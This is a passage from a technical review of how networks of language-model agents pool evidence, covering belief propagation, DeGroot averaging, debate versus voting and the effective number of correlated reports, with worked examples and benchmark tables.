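log bᵢ(new) = log bᵢ(initial) + αᵢ × sum of log m(f→i) over the check nodes f

and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. The damping factor is

αᵢ = 1 − (Eᵢcᵢ)^γ / sum of (Eⱼcⱼ)^γ over all models j

where E is a model's past accuracy divided by its error rate, c is its confidence in its favourite option, and γ controls how sharply the system favours strong models. Ordinary damping mixes a new message with the previous one, whereas this version reduces how much a model listens to the others. If γ is 1, the 80% model is 90% confident and the two 60% models are each 60% confident, the factors are 0.33, 0.83 and 0.83. The strong model therefore takes in only a third of what it hears.

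If the confident model is wrong, the shield protects the error. Suppose there are two options, the strong model gives the right one a probability of 0.10, and both weak models give it 0.60. Assume four active checks, all weighting models by past accuracy. (The real checks use different weights, and the system first softens the models' beliefs, which would reduce the effect.)

| Probability of the right answer | Strong model | Each weak model |
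|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| After round one | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| After round two | 0.006 | 0.003 |

Adding up the log-odds of three independent models would give the right answer a probability of 0.20. The system instead becomes almost certain of the wrong answer, for two reasons. First, four checks average the same few beliefs, and the update adds their messages as if they were separate evidence. Second, the weak models take on the strong model's belief in round one and send it back in round two. Restarting from the initial belief in every round stops the total from growing without limit, but a belief can still return to its source.

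Mehrabi and colleagues prove a limit on how far the anchor's belief can move under damping, regardless of the number of rounds. In the example, this limit is 1.22 in round one. A probability can't change by more than 1, so the limit adds no constraint. They report no test in which the anchor was confidently wrong.

The benchmarks were MMLU (57 academic and professional subjects), MMLU-Pro (harder questions with ten options), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MedMCQA (medical entrance exams). The models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and most were specialised for a field such as law or medicine.

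| Accuracy (%) | Best single model | Best rival system | Anchor before messages | Anchor after messages | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 77.61 | 79.18 | 77.31 | 78.43 | 79.80 |
| MMLU-Pro | 53.90 | 54.78 | 52.30 | 53.21 | 55.36 |
| GPQA | 33.84 | 40.54 | 40.61 | 42.14 | 43.64 |
| MedMCQA | 55.22 | 60.04 | 59.23 | 61.12 | 62.83 |

The paper's headline gain of 10.81 points on GPQA is over a single general-purpose model. The gain over the best rival system is 3.10 points, or about six of the benchmark's 198 questions. The program picks the anchor for each question by past accuracy, and on GPQA the anchor matched the best rival before any message passing. Message passing added 0.9 to 1.9 points to the anchor's accuracy across the four benchmarks. The checks overlap heavily, since a version with only the check based on the gap between options scored 43.30% on GPQA.

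The clearer advantage is efficiency. On MMLU-Pro, the system used three model calls and 357 tokens per question, whereas the best rival used 11 calls and about 19,000 tokens because its models read and revised one another's written answers. But the system requires access to the models' answer probabilities, questions with known answers to estimate the models' past accuracy, and a fixed list of options. The paper reports accuracy but not the calibration of the final probabilities, so we can't tell from the benchmarks whether repeated evidence made the system overconfident.

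### Density evolution and stopping sets

Mehrabi and colleagues borrowed the layout of their graph from low-density parity-check codes, which protect transmitted data. In such a code, each parity check covers a few bits and requires an even number of them to be 1. If every bit either arrives correctly or goes missing, a check with exactly one missing bit can recover it, which may allow another check to recover a second bit.

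Density evolution predicts how far this process will go in a very large random network. Let ε be the fraction of bits that go missing, and suppose each bit belongs to d checks and each check covers k bits. If x is the probability that a message from a bit to a check is still blank, then after another round it is

x(new) = ε × [1 − (1 − x)^(k−1)]^(d−1)

A check can recover a missing bit only if its other k − 1 bits are all known, which has probability (1 − x)^(k−1). The bit's message stays blank if the bit went missing and none of its other d − 1 checks can recover it. With d = 3 and k = 6, the formula has a sharp threshold at about 43% of bits missing. If 40% are missing at the start, the checks eventually recover essentially every bit, but at 45%, about 32% of all bits are never recovered.

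*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) extends this analysis to agents that check one another's work. The bits become claims that may be true or false, such as the steps of a proof, and the parity checks become verifiers, such as proof-checking programs or software tests. An agent may abstain, a verifier may fail to give a result, and a message may get lost. The paper proves that the rates of these three failures can't be combined into a single noise level, so a designer has to consider each one when deciding whether improving the agents, verifiers or message formats would help most.

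A typical verifier passes a group of claims only if they are all true, so a pass confirms every claim in the group. A failure shows which claim is false only if all the others are already known to be true.

In the paper's example, agents check a four-step proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, and step 3 contains an error. One verifier covers steps 1, 2 and 3, a second covers 2, 3 and 4, and a third covers 1 and 4. The agents checking steps 1 and 2 confirm them, those checking 3 and 4 abstain, and the second verifier times out. The third verifier's check passes, which confirms step 4. The first verifier's check fails, and since steps 1 and 2 are sound, the error must be in step 3.

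If the agent checking step 2 also abstains, the process gets stuck. The first verifier's failed check shows that step 2 or step 3 is wrong, but not which. Even if the second verifier were working, its check would also fail and would not narrow it down. Steps 2 and 3 now form a stopping set, a group of unresolved claims that no working check can resolve using what is known outside the group. More rounds cannot help, but a new verifier that covers step 2 and not step 3 would settle both. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik prove that adding suitable checks of this kind can remove every stopping set up to a chosen size.

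Density evolution assumes that the network is locally tree-like, meaning that short loops are rare and the messages reaching a check come from separate parts of the network. It also assumes that failures are independent. Systematic short loops break the first assumption, as does a verifier or agent linked to a large share of the network. Agents that run on the same model can break the second by abstaining on the same claims. If two agents each abstain 10% of the time, both abstain in 1% of cases when their failures are independent, but in 10% when they always fail together. A check stalls when two claims in its group are missing, so the formula would predict too few unresolved claims when agents tend to fail together.

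Loops do less damage to verified claims than to probabilities. A verified claim is true, and hearing so twice adds nothing, so a loop may leave claims unresolved but cannot create false confidence. This holds only if no agent or verifier ever confirms anything false. Suppose the agent checking step 3 wrongly approves it and the agent checking step 2 abstains. The rule then concludes that step 2, which is sound, contains the error. The theory therefore suits formal proof checkers much better than language models that judge one another's arguments. According to the paper that presents it, confidently wrong messages need a different analysis.

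### A language model that supplies evidence

A language model can also leave the inference to a graph and only supply the evidence, as in the system from *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*. The system plays a simplified version of the hidden-role game Avalon, in which four good players try to identify two evil ones. In one example from the paper, five players, two of them evil, send out two teams, Alice with Bob and then Carol with Dave, and both teams fail. Each team must include an evil player, so Eve is certainly good. Versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters failed to infer this.

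In the system's graph, one factor requires exactly two players to be evil. Other factors estimate each player's role from the teams, votes and results so far, using a small neural network trained on more than 100,000 games. The language model processes the players' conversation and classifies only whether suspicion of each player should go up, go down or stay the same. The program turns that label into a prior of 0.5 + β, 0.5 − β or 0.5. The designers avoided asking for a probability because language models often handle numbers poorly.

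The value of β caps the influence of the conversation. At a β of 0.05, the conversation can shift the odds to 11 to 9 at most, and at 0.25 to 3 to 1. The cap matters because the model's input also includes the graph's current belief, so its judgement may repeat evidence already included in that belief. A low cap also limits the harm when a weak model reads the conversation. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, raising β from 0.05 to 0.25 cut the accuracy of the system's beliefs from 0.89 to 0.76. With a 405-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy stayed between 0.88 and 0.90.

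Teams of these agents won 60 of 80 games against four kinds of computer opponent. Teams using the full DeepSeek-R1 won 57 but wrote more than ten times as much text. Most of the strength came from the graph. Teams using the 8-billion-parameter model still won 75% of games when the conversation had no influence on the graph's beliefs. Against human opponents, the system won 67% of 15 games, compared with 27% for agents using OpenAI's o4-mini. With so few games, the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054).

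## Averaging neighbours' opinions and debating

An agent in a loopy network could avoid double counting by working out what each neighbour must have heard before it spoke. This needs no special messages, but it can require an enormous amount of Bayesian reasoning. People and programs therefore tend to use simpler rules, such as moving towards the average of their neighbours' opinions.

### The cost of exact reasoning

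*Bayesian Decision Making in Groups is Hard* (Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2017) studies networks in which each agent gets one private signal, then announces its favoured answer or its full belief to its neighbours in every round. The signals are conditionally independent, and everyone knows the network and how reliable each signal is. The first announcements are easy to interpret because each reflects only the sender's own signal. After that, neighbours' beliefs draw on some of the same signals, and each agent has to work out how much they overlap.

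They proved that computing the correct belief is already NP-hard after the second exchange, even if the signals are yes-or-no and the agents announce their full beliefs. A fast general method would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems that computer scientists believe have none. Approximating the belief is no easier, because it is hard even to tell whether it is close to 0 or close to 1.

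One of the proofs uses two layers of agents. Each agent in the first layer has a private yes or no. Each agent in the second layer hears two of them and announces yes if at least one said yes. An observer hears only the second layer's announcements, which are all yes. To judge the evidence, the observer has to estimate how many first-layer agents had a yes. That depends on the smallest set of them that could explain all the announcements, and finding such a set is NP-hard.

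The obvious method is to list every combination of signals the agents could have received, work out what each agent would have announced in each case, and cross out the combinations that don't match the actual announcements. For 20 agents with yes-or-no signals, the bound on the running time includes a factor of 2³⁹, or about 550 billion. *Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard* (2018) proves an even stronger hardness result.

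These are worst-case results. The proofs use contrived networks and very improbable signals, and Hązła and colleagues leave open whether typical cases are hard. They also give a fast method for networks in which every agent directly hears everyone whose opinions can reach its neighbours. The problem is hard because agents must infer hidden signals from opinions, so agents that forwarded the signals themselves, with labels, would avoid this difficulty.

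### DeGroot averaging

The best-known simple rule is the one that the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed in 1974. In each round, every agent replaces its opinion with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' opinions:

xᵢ(new) = wᵢ₁x₁ + wᵢ₂x₂ + … + wᵢₙxₙ

The weight wᵢⱼ is the trust that agent i places in agent j. Each agent's weights add up to 1 and stay fixed from round to round. The agents are certain to reach a consensus if opinions can travel from any agent to any other, directly or through others, and at least one agent gives some weight to its own opinion. Without the second condition, two agents could adopt each other's opinions every round and never agree.

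The consensus is a weighted average of the opening opinions, π₁x₁(0) + … + πₙxₙ(0). The weight πⱼ is agent j's influence, and it satisfies

πⱼ = π₁w₁ⱼ + π₂w₂ⱼ + … + πₙwₙⱼ

so an agent is influential if influential agents trust it. Nothing in the formula depends on how accurate the agent is.

Suppose five agents estimate a firm's revenue, which is actually 100 million. Agent A is linked to the other four, who have no links to one another. Each agent gives equal weight to itself and each of its neighbours. A first estimates 130 million, and the others each estimate 100 million. If the five estimates are independent and equally reliable, the best way to combine them is the plain average, 106 million.

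| Round | A's estimate | Each other agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 130.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 | 106.0 | 115.0 |
| 2 | 113.2 | 110.5 |
| 3 | 111.0 | 111.9 |
| Consensus | 111.5 | 111.5 |

A has the best possible estimate after one round, but its estimate then gets worse. Half of each 115 that A hears in round two comes from A's own opening estimate, but A averages the 115s in as though they were new information. A ends up with an influence of 5/13, or 0.38, instead of the correct 0.20, so the group's error is 11.5 instead of 6. This weighting would be right only if the variance of A's errors were two fifths of each other agent's.

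In 2003, DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel gave the name "persuasion bias" to the mistake of treating repeated information as new. This bias makes a person's influence depend on how well connected they are as well as on how much they know. A dishonest agent with many connections could therefore steer the group, so some versions of these rules try to limit the effect of Byzantine agents.

Golub and Jackson showed in 2010 that a large group can still reach the right answer by averaging. The consensus approaches the truth as the group grows if the opening errors are independent and average out to zero, and if the most influential agent's influence shrinks to zero. In a ring with equal weights, every agent's influence is 1/n, so the second condition holds. In a star like the one above, the central agent's influence is n/(3n − 2), which stays above a third however many agents are added. If each opening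 estimate is typically off by 30, the consensus of 100 agents is typically off by 3 in a ring but by about 10 in a star.

When the opinions are probabilities, DeGroot averaging amounts to repeated linear pooling, so it leaves agents with independent evidence underconfident. In the triangle of agents who each report 70%, averaging would avoid the runaway confidence of loopy belief propagation, but the agents would stay at 70%.

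### Stubborn agents and new evidence

The Friedkin–Johnsen model adds a pull towards each agent's opening opinion:

xᵢ(new) = λ × (weighted average of current opinions) + (1 − λ) × xᵢ(0)

If λ is 1, this is DeGroot averaging. If λ is below 1, the agents' estimates eventually stop changing but usually still differ. With λ at 0.8, the five agents in the revenue example end with A at 114.5 and the others at 109.7. Because the agents hold on to their opening estimates, A's error doesn't spread quite as far, but A is also kept from correcting it.

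Neither model allows for evidence that arrives after the start. Non-Bayesian social learning does, by giving each agent a new private signal every round. The agent first updates its belief on the signal by Bayes' theorem and then averages the result with its neighbours' updated beliefs. In the version that Firsova, Khammassi and colleagues, in *Non-Bayesian Social Learning for Modeling Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, tested, the averaging is logarithmic pooling. For a yes-or-no state, if ℓᵢ is the agent's log-odds and eᵢ the log of the new signal's likelihood ratio, the two steps are

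sᵢ = ℓᵢ + eᵢ

ℓᵢ(new) = wᵢ₁s₁ + wᵢ₂s₂ + … + wᵢₙsₙ

Every agent's belief in the true answer approaches 1 if four conditions hold:

- The network meets the conditions for a DeGroot consensus.
- No single signal can settle the question.
- For every false answer, at least one agent receives signals that distinguish it from the true one.
- No agent starts by giving any answer a probability of zero.

The theorem also assumes that agents know how probable their signals are under each answer and that new signals keep arriving independently. Agents that all misread a clue in the same way could therefore become confident in a false answer.

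Even when the conditions hold, averaging slows learning. Suppose three fully linked agents with equal weights each receive a new 70% report every round. On average, a report adds 0.339 to the log-odds of the truth, so exact pooling gains 1.017 per round. The averaging agents gain only 0.339, because each report gets a third of its proper weight. After ten rounds their log-odds average 3.39, a belief of about 0.97, whereas exact pooling of the same 30 reports typically gives more than 0.9999.

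### How language models behave

Firsova and colleagues tested non-Bayesian learning on agents running gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. Networks of 12 and 23 agents had to identify a film from three candidates, and the answer was always *Pulp Fiction*. In each of 15 rounds, every agent received a private tag, such as a word describing the film's theme, and stated a new belief. It then revised this belief after seeing those of its neighbours. To make the task harder for the larger network, the researchers split some tags into single words and occasionally gave an agent a tag from the wrong film.

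To predict the beliefs, the researchers showed the same model each tag on its own and recorded the probabilities it gave the three films. They then applied the two-step rule with equal weights for all neighbours. Averaged over ten runs, the agents' beliefs closely followed the predicted ones and concentrated on the right film. The gap between prediction and behaviour stayed roughly the same over the 15 rounds.

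In the test, the model combined numbers much as the rule does, but the set-up favoured this result. Two prompts led the agents through the rule's two steps in order, and the experiment met the conditions for reaching the truth. The predictions also used the model's own readings of the tags, so the comparison could not test whether those readings were correct.

Agents followed DeGroot averaging much less closely when they debated in words. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues ran 20 agents on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash for 80 rounds. The topics included Bitcoin, veganism, euthanasia and remote work. Each agent's prompt set its starting position (for, against or neutral) and the weight it should give its own previous opinion (60% or 80%). A second model scored every message, and the researchers converted the scores to a scale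 from 0 (against) to 1 (for).

The agents did reach near-consensus. On a 0-to-1 scale, the standard deviation of their final scores averaged 0.083 across 315 experiments, and 0.165 across another 108 without numerical weights in the prompts. But DeGroot's formula could not predict where they would end up. Its root mean squared error was 0.32. When the researchers sorted the outcomes into for, neutral and against, the formula was right 32% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

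Another 150 experiments, on Bitcoin and veganism, started with large majorities on one side. Groups that started in favour of Bitcoin could turn against it, whereas groups that started against it tended to stay there. Groups discussing veganism drifted towards approval. The researchers attribute these patterns to biases from the model's training. Twenty agents may therefore agree because they share one model's leanings, in which case their consensus is weak evidence of the opinions they started with.

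The network still determined how fast the agents agreed. In theory, disagreement halves every ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|) rounds, where λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue, by absolute value, of the table of trust weights. In the five-agent star, λ₂ is 0.5, so disagreement halves about once a round. Yazici and colleagues measured halving times that closely matched this formula.

The results may differ because the film agents received new evidence every round about a question with a definite answer, while the debating agents had only an assigned stance and no evidence that gave them a reason to keep it.

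### Opinions that leave their starting range

DeGroot averaging and the Friedkin–Johnsen model keep every opinion within the range of the opening opinions, because each new opinion is an average of earlier ones. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, found that opinions in groups of language models often leave this range. Three agents in a one-way ring diagnosed a disease from a list of symptoms, choosing from 42 diseases. In each of the five rounds after the opening one, every agent saw its own previous answer and one neighbour's, then gave new probabilities for its top five diseases. Each model had 30 runs, three for each of ten cases.

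| | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen3-32B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs where the right disease rose more than 0.10 above every opening belief | 77% | 23% | 27% |
| Mean rise above the highest opening belief | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Runs where the group's final favourite was right | 43% | 57% | 57% |

In one Llama run, the probability of COVID rose from 0.60 to 0.93. The difference between models depends on the threshold, since all three models exceeded the range by at least 0.02 in about 75% of runs.

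Pokharel and Dantu explain the rise with a hidden anchor, a belief that the agent never states but keeps moving towards:

xᵢ(new) = xᵢ + α(neighbour's opinion − xᵢ) + βᵢ(anchorᵢ − xᵢ)

Suppose all three agents start at 0.60 and have anchors at 0.95. With β at 0.34, the estimated average for Llama, every agent reaches 0.91 after five rounds, even though the agents never disagree with each other. If each agent's anchor is its opening opinion, the formula becomes the Friedkin–Johnsen model.

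To check that the anchor formula's extra freedom was not just fitting noise, Pokharel and Dantu fitted each formula to two runs of a case and predicted the round-by-round changes in the third. For Llama, the anchor formula explained 44% of the variation on average, compared with about 5% for either older formula. It did no better than the older formulas for Qwen and much worse for gpt-oss. No formula explained more than about 10% of the variation for Qwen or 13% for gpt-oss. Pokharel and Dantu acknowledge that the positive result rests on one model and that they inferred the anchors without finding them inside it.

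Agents with independent evidence should often leave their starting range. But these agents were all given the same symptoms and ran on the same model, so their agreement added no observation that could justify greater confidence. Reconsidering may have improved their reasoning, but Llama, whose beliefs moved most, was also the least accurate.

### Why debate may not raise accuracy

In a typical multi-agent debate, several copies of a model each answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. After a few rounds they vote. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, asked how much the discussion adds to the vote. They ran five agents on seven benchmarks, with three debate designs and two, three or five rounds. The table gives the average accuracy for each model.

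| Average accuracy (%) | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Best of the nine debate versions | 73.8 | 69.9 |
| Vote without debate | 76.9 | 72.4 |

Debate did better than voting on some benchmarks, including professional medicine for Qwen, but not on average. A larger 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 94.3% on school mathematics problems with voting and at most 94.0% with debate.

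Their explanation treats an agent's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. The agent gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the counts. After each round it adds one to the count of every answer it has seen, including its own. If the right answer has a share p of a total count S, and n agents with the same belief each give an answer, the expected number of right answers is np. The expected new share is therefore

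(Sp + np) / (S + n) = p

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. Suppose five agents each begin with counts of 6 for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one. If three of the five answers are right, the counts become 9 and 6, and the right answer's share stays at 0.60. Four right answers raise the share to 0.67 and two lower it to 0.53, but its expected value is exactly 0.60.

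The five answers are random draws from a belief the agents already share, so they carry no new information about the question, but the agents update as though they were observations of the truth. This double counting leaves the average belief unchanged but makes the agents' errors more alike, because they all add the same answers. In the example, after one round of debate, the agents' average accuracy stays at 60%, but the accuracy of their vote falls from 68.3% to 67.5%.

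The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it hears, itself included. This condition holds if all the agents are identical and hear one another, if they are isolated, or if they form separate groups of identical, fully linked agents. It can fail if some agents know more than others. Agents in the model also count answers without weighing the arguments for them, so they cannot recognise that one argument is better than four others.

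Choi and colleagues report that the agents' average accuracy stayed nearly flat from round to round, as the theory predicts. The arithmetic results fit the theory less well. Qwen scored 99% on these problems when the agents voted without debate, but 67% when they voted after three rounds of open debate. The 67% is well below the single-agent average of 81%, so the debate seems to have made the answers worse.

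They then tried to shift agents' beliefs toward the correct answers. When a program with access to the correct answers stopped agents from abandoning them, Qwen's average rose as high as 83.6%. This is impossible in practice, so they also tested rules that use the previous round's majority answer in place of the correct one. Making agents keep an answer that matched the majority, or adopt the majority's answer 30% of the time, raised two-round debate from 73.3% to about 76.3%, still slightly below a vote without debate.

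### Confidence and diverse starting answers

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reply in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* that agents can improve on the martingale if they also state their confidence. Each agent then adds the stated confidence, instead of 1, to the count. If right answers tend to come with higher confidence, the expected belief in the right answer rises over time.

In the example with counts of 6 and 4, suppose right answers have a confidence of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.5. After one round, the expected belief rises from 0.600 to 0.626. If the confidences are swapped, it falls to 0.574. Debate therefore amplifies any relation between confidence and correctness, and language models are often confident when they are wrong.

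For this reason Zhu and colleagues trained their agents first. One stage of reinforcement learning rewarded confidence that matched correctness. Another rewarded correct answers and well-calibrated confidence during debate, so that agents would learn to use one another's signals. At one point the agents stopped discussing and gave only their answers, so the researchers added a reward for phrases such as "I agree".

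Their second change was to start with more varied answers. They sampled ten and picked five that included as many distinct answers as possible. This raised the chance of having at least one correct answer among the five from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B. It does not alter how beliefs change during the debate.

The argument for variety depends on an assumption that is not part of the counting model, that a debate with more distinct answers is more likely to end correctly. In the counting model, the outcome depends on the share of answers that are right, and selecting for variety can reduce that share. If seven of ten answers are right and the other three are all different, a varied set of five may contain only two right answers. Variety then helps only if the agents can recognise the better argument. In ordinary debates, the correlation between initial variety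 and improvement was very weak, at 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama.

The table compares ordinary debate and voting with a system that has both changes. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems.

| Accuracy (%) | Debate | Vote | Varied start and trained confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen | 84.7 | 90.8 | 93.2 |
| GSM8K, Llama | 85.0 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| MMLU, Qwen | 72.7 | 76.4 | 76.9 |
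| MMLU, Llama | 68.0 | 71.1 | 71.3 |
| GPQA, Qwen | 33.9 | 33.5 | 36.1 |
| GPQA, Llama | 31.6 | 29.0 | 35.2 |

The full system beat voting in all six comparisons, but by only 0.2 to 0.5 points on MMLU. Starting from varied answers without trained confidence did worse than voting on MMLU, by 2.1 points for Qwen and 2.4 for Llama. Some of the full system's advantage may come from extra computation, since it sampled ten answers and then held a debate, while voting used one answer from each of five agents. Zhu and colleagues tested only identical agents that all received one another's messages, so the results may not carry over to mixed models or sparser networks.

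Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, use confidence to decide whether to hold a discussion at all. A leading agent answers alone and consults one other agent at a time only if the probabilities behind its answer suggest that it is unsure. They prove that this raises accuracy by at least

P(leader unsure) × ρ × δ

where ρ is the chance that a consulted agent has a strong right answer, given that the leader is unsure, and δ is the improvement from seeing one. If the leader is unsure about 30% of questions, ρ is 0.5 and δ is 0.2, the gain is at least three percentage points. The proof assumes that consulting others does no harm on average when none of them has a right answer. They report accuracy comparable to that of multi-agent systems for about 1.3 times the tokens of a single agent.

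Yoa and colleagues build on a 2025 theorem by Hu and co-workers, which shows that debate can beat voting if at least one agent starts with a strong right answer. The theorem assumes that agents' responses are independent of one another once the idea behind the answers is fixed. Copies of one model that share a misconception may break this assumption, and they are also the least likely to include an agent that starts out right.

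## How much dependent reports are worth

Three agreeing agents may supply three pieces of evidence, one, or something in between, depending on how closely their errors are linked. Whoever combines the reports has to find out how closely, but Bara proved that they cannot in general do so by inspecting the reports.

### What agreement leaves open

Take a 50:50 prior and two reports, both reading yes and each right with probability p. If the second is a copy of the first, the exact posterior is p. If the two are conditionally independent, it is

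p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

With p at 0.7 these are the 0.700 and 0.845 of the running example. A rule that sees only the reports gets the same input in both cases, so it must give the same output, q. The two correct beliefs are 0.145 apart, and no single number can be less than half that distance from both. Whatever q is, the rule will be wrong by at least 0.072 in one of the two cases. For any p above one half, the unavoidable error is

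p(1 − p)(2p − 1) / (2[p² + (1 − p)²])

Choosing q at random doesn't help, because the expected errors in the two cases still add up to at least 0.145. This bound holds even if the rule uses the true value of p, which a real aggregator often has to guess.

The theorem still allows a sensible compromise. If half of all second reports are copies, the right belief after two yeses is 0.753. An aggregator that knew this frequency would be calibrated over many cases, although it would be too confident about every copied pair and not confident enough about every independent one. A track record would also help, because two independent agents that are each right 70% of the time disagree on 42% of questions, while a copier never disagrees with its source. Twenty questions without a disagreement would therefore make independence very unlikely.

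But even an unlimited record of answers can't show whether agents agree because they are right. *Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026) proves this for agents with a shared representation, meaning that their answers depend on the truth only through a common summary of each item. Suppose all the agents classify the same loan applications as looking sound, approve those, and reject the rest. If 80% of the applications that look sound are sound, and 20% of the others are, the agents always agree and are right 80% of the time. If the two percentages were swapped, the agents would give the same answers and be right 20% of the time.

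The shared representation also sets a minimum error rate, however many agents there are and however their answers are combined. If η is the probability that the answer is yes given the shared representation, the error rate is at least the average of the smaller of η and 1 − η. In the loan example, this minimum is 20%. Methods such as Dawid–Skene estimate agents' error rates from their answers alone. According to Chang and Zhang, such methods measure error against whatever the agents have in common, and only outside information can show that what they have in common is the truth.

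### The effective number of reports

If the dependence is known, its cost is easy to calculate for numerical estimates. Suppose m agents estimate a firm's revenue, each with an error of variance v, and any two errors have correlation r. The variance of the sum of their errors contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

mv + m(m − 1)rv

Dividing by m² gives the variance of the error in their average:

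v[1 + (m − 1)r] / m

The average of n independent reports would have an error variance of v/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of reports:

n = m / [1 + (m − 1)r]

Survey statisticians have used this correction since the 1960s. Bara shows that it measures the evidence exactly if the errors are jointly normal, with equal variances and equal correlations. As m grows, n approaches a ceiling of 1/r. With a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand reports are worth fewer than ten independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* valued ten language-model judges at 3.51 independent ones. If this formula applies, their correlation is about 0.21 and the ceiling is just under five judges.

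The correlation has a simple interpretation if the reports are readings of one source. Let the source be wrong by an amount with variance σ², and let each agent's reading add an error of its own with variance ν². Averaging many readings removes the reading errors but leaves the source's error untouched, and

r = σ² / (σ² + ν²)

Exact copies add no reading error, so r is 1 and any number of them is worth one report. Separate readings of one source have an r between 0 and 1, so extra readings help up to a point. Reports from separate sources, read separately, have an r of 0, so m of them are worth m reports.

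An aggregator can therefore err by counting every reading as new evidence, which exaggerates confidence, or by keeping only one reading per source, which discards whatever the others would have corrected. According to Bara, reports derived from a body of evidence cannot together contain more information about the state than the evidence itself, even if errors are not normally distributed. But a language model asked only to paraphrase a report may correct it using knowledge from its training, in which case that knowledge is a further source.

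Agents that run on one model may also misread a source in the same way. If their reading errors have correlation γ, the correlation between reports rises to

r = (σ² + γν²) / (σ² + ν²)

and the ceiling falls accordingly. The table applies the formula to the values that Bara measured for a small language model. In the third column, the agents' reading errors are assumed to be unrelated. The fourth uses their measured correlation.

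| Reports | Exact copies | One source, r = 0.33 | One source, r = 0.81 | Separate sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 4 |
| 16 | 1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 16 |
| 32 | 1 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 32 |
| Ceiling | 1 | 3.0 | 1.2 | none |

For yes-or-no reports the formula is only a rough guide, and an aggregator that relies on it can still be overconfident. Suppose a source is right 80% of the time and each agent reads it correctly with probability 5/6. Each report is then right 70% of the time, as in the running example, and the correlation between the agents' errors is 0.34. By the formula, any number of these reports is worth at most about three independent ones, and three independent yeses would justify a belief of 0.927. But the source is wrong 20% of the time, so the belief can never exceed 0.80. Two yeses from these agents justify 0.777, and three justify 0.795.

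### Thirty-two readings of one memo

Bara's measurements come from the experiments with fictional companies, which used more than 20,000 calls to a small model. Because the companies were invented, the model could not have learned their revenues in training. Each memo covered three business segments. It gave the first segment's revenue, the second's as a percentage of the first, and the third's as growth over an earlier quarter. The memo never gave the total, so the agent had to work it out. True revenues varied around 500 with a standard deviation of 100, and the total implied by a memo typically differed from the true figure by 50.

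On 100 companies set aside for calibration, the memos' own errors accounted for about a third of the variance, so r was 0.33 and 32 reports were worth 2.8 independent ones. Bara then pooled between 1 and 32 reports on a single memo for each of 300 other companies. Treating the reports as independent cut coverage from 94.0% to 26.3%, while allowing for the shared memo kept it between 85% and 94%. Mean log loss rose only from 5.57 to 5.81 with this correction, but to 18.63 without it.

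The corrected intervals were still somewhat too narrow because the agent tended to make the same mistakes each time it read a memo. The correlation between its reading errors was 0.719, which raises r to 0.81 and makes 32 reports worth only about 1.2 independent ones. This closely matches the results for the 300 companies, where going from one report to 32 cut the variance of the pooled error by a factor of only 1.22. When Bara also allowed for the shared reading errors, coverage stayed between 94.0% and 95.3%. He decided to test this refinement only after the simpler correction had failed, but he estimated the correlation from the calibration companies alone.

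Another test kept the number of reports at 16 and varied how many memos they came from. With a single memo, coverage was 40.0% for pooling that assumed independence and 86.0% for pooling that allowed for the shared memo. With 16 memos, both methods reached 92.7% and had practically identical log losses, so having many reports did no harm when each had its own source.

Bara also tested whether a filter could detect from the wording of reports that they shared a source. For each of 200 companies, four reports came either from one memo or from four. A program replaced the explanation in each report with stock text, so that the four explanations were worded either alike or differently, and left the estimates unchanged. The filter converted the explanations into lists of numbers that represent meaning and grouped similar ones.

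Changing the wording changed the number of groups by an average of 1.425. Increasing the number of memos from one to four changed it by 0.040, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The filter merged 62% of pairs that came from different memos but had similar wording, and separated 85% of pairs that came from one memo but had different wording. Bara tried every possible similarity threshold, and at least one of these error rates was always 84.6% or higher. When reports on one memo were worded differently, the filter wrongly counted them as separate evidence, and coverage fell by 12.5 percentage points.

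All these results come from one small model and one kind of synthetic memo. A stronger model would probably make fewer arithmetic mistakes, so its reading errors would matter less, but it could not correct the error in the memo. The stock explanations were deliberately artificial, so they show that a similarity filter can fail badly, but not how often it would fail with explanations that agents write themselves.

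### Larger juries

Under Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem, a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows, provided that each juror is right more than half the time and the jurors' errors are independent. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) showed, as Bara recounts, that this guarantee can fail if the votes all derive from one body of evidence. If that evidence is misleading, as evidence sometimes is, even perfectly competent jurors will reach the wrong verdict together.

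The source that is right 80% of the time shows the difference. Each juror alone is right 70% of the time in both columns of the table.

| Jurors | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 75.6% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 79.7% |
| 101 | over 99.99% | 80.0% |

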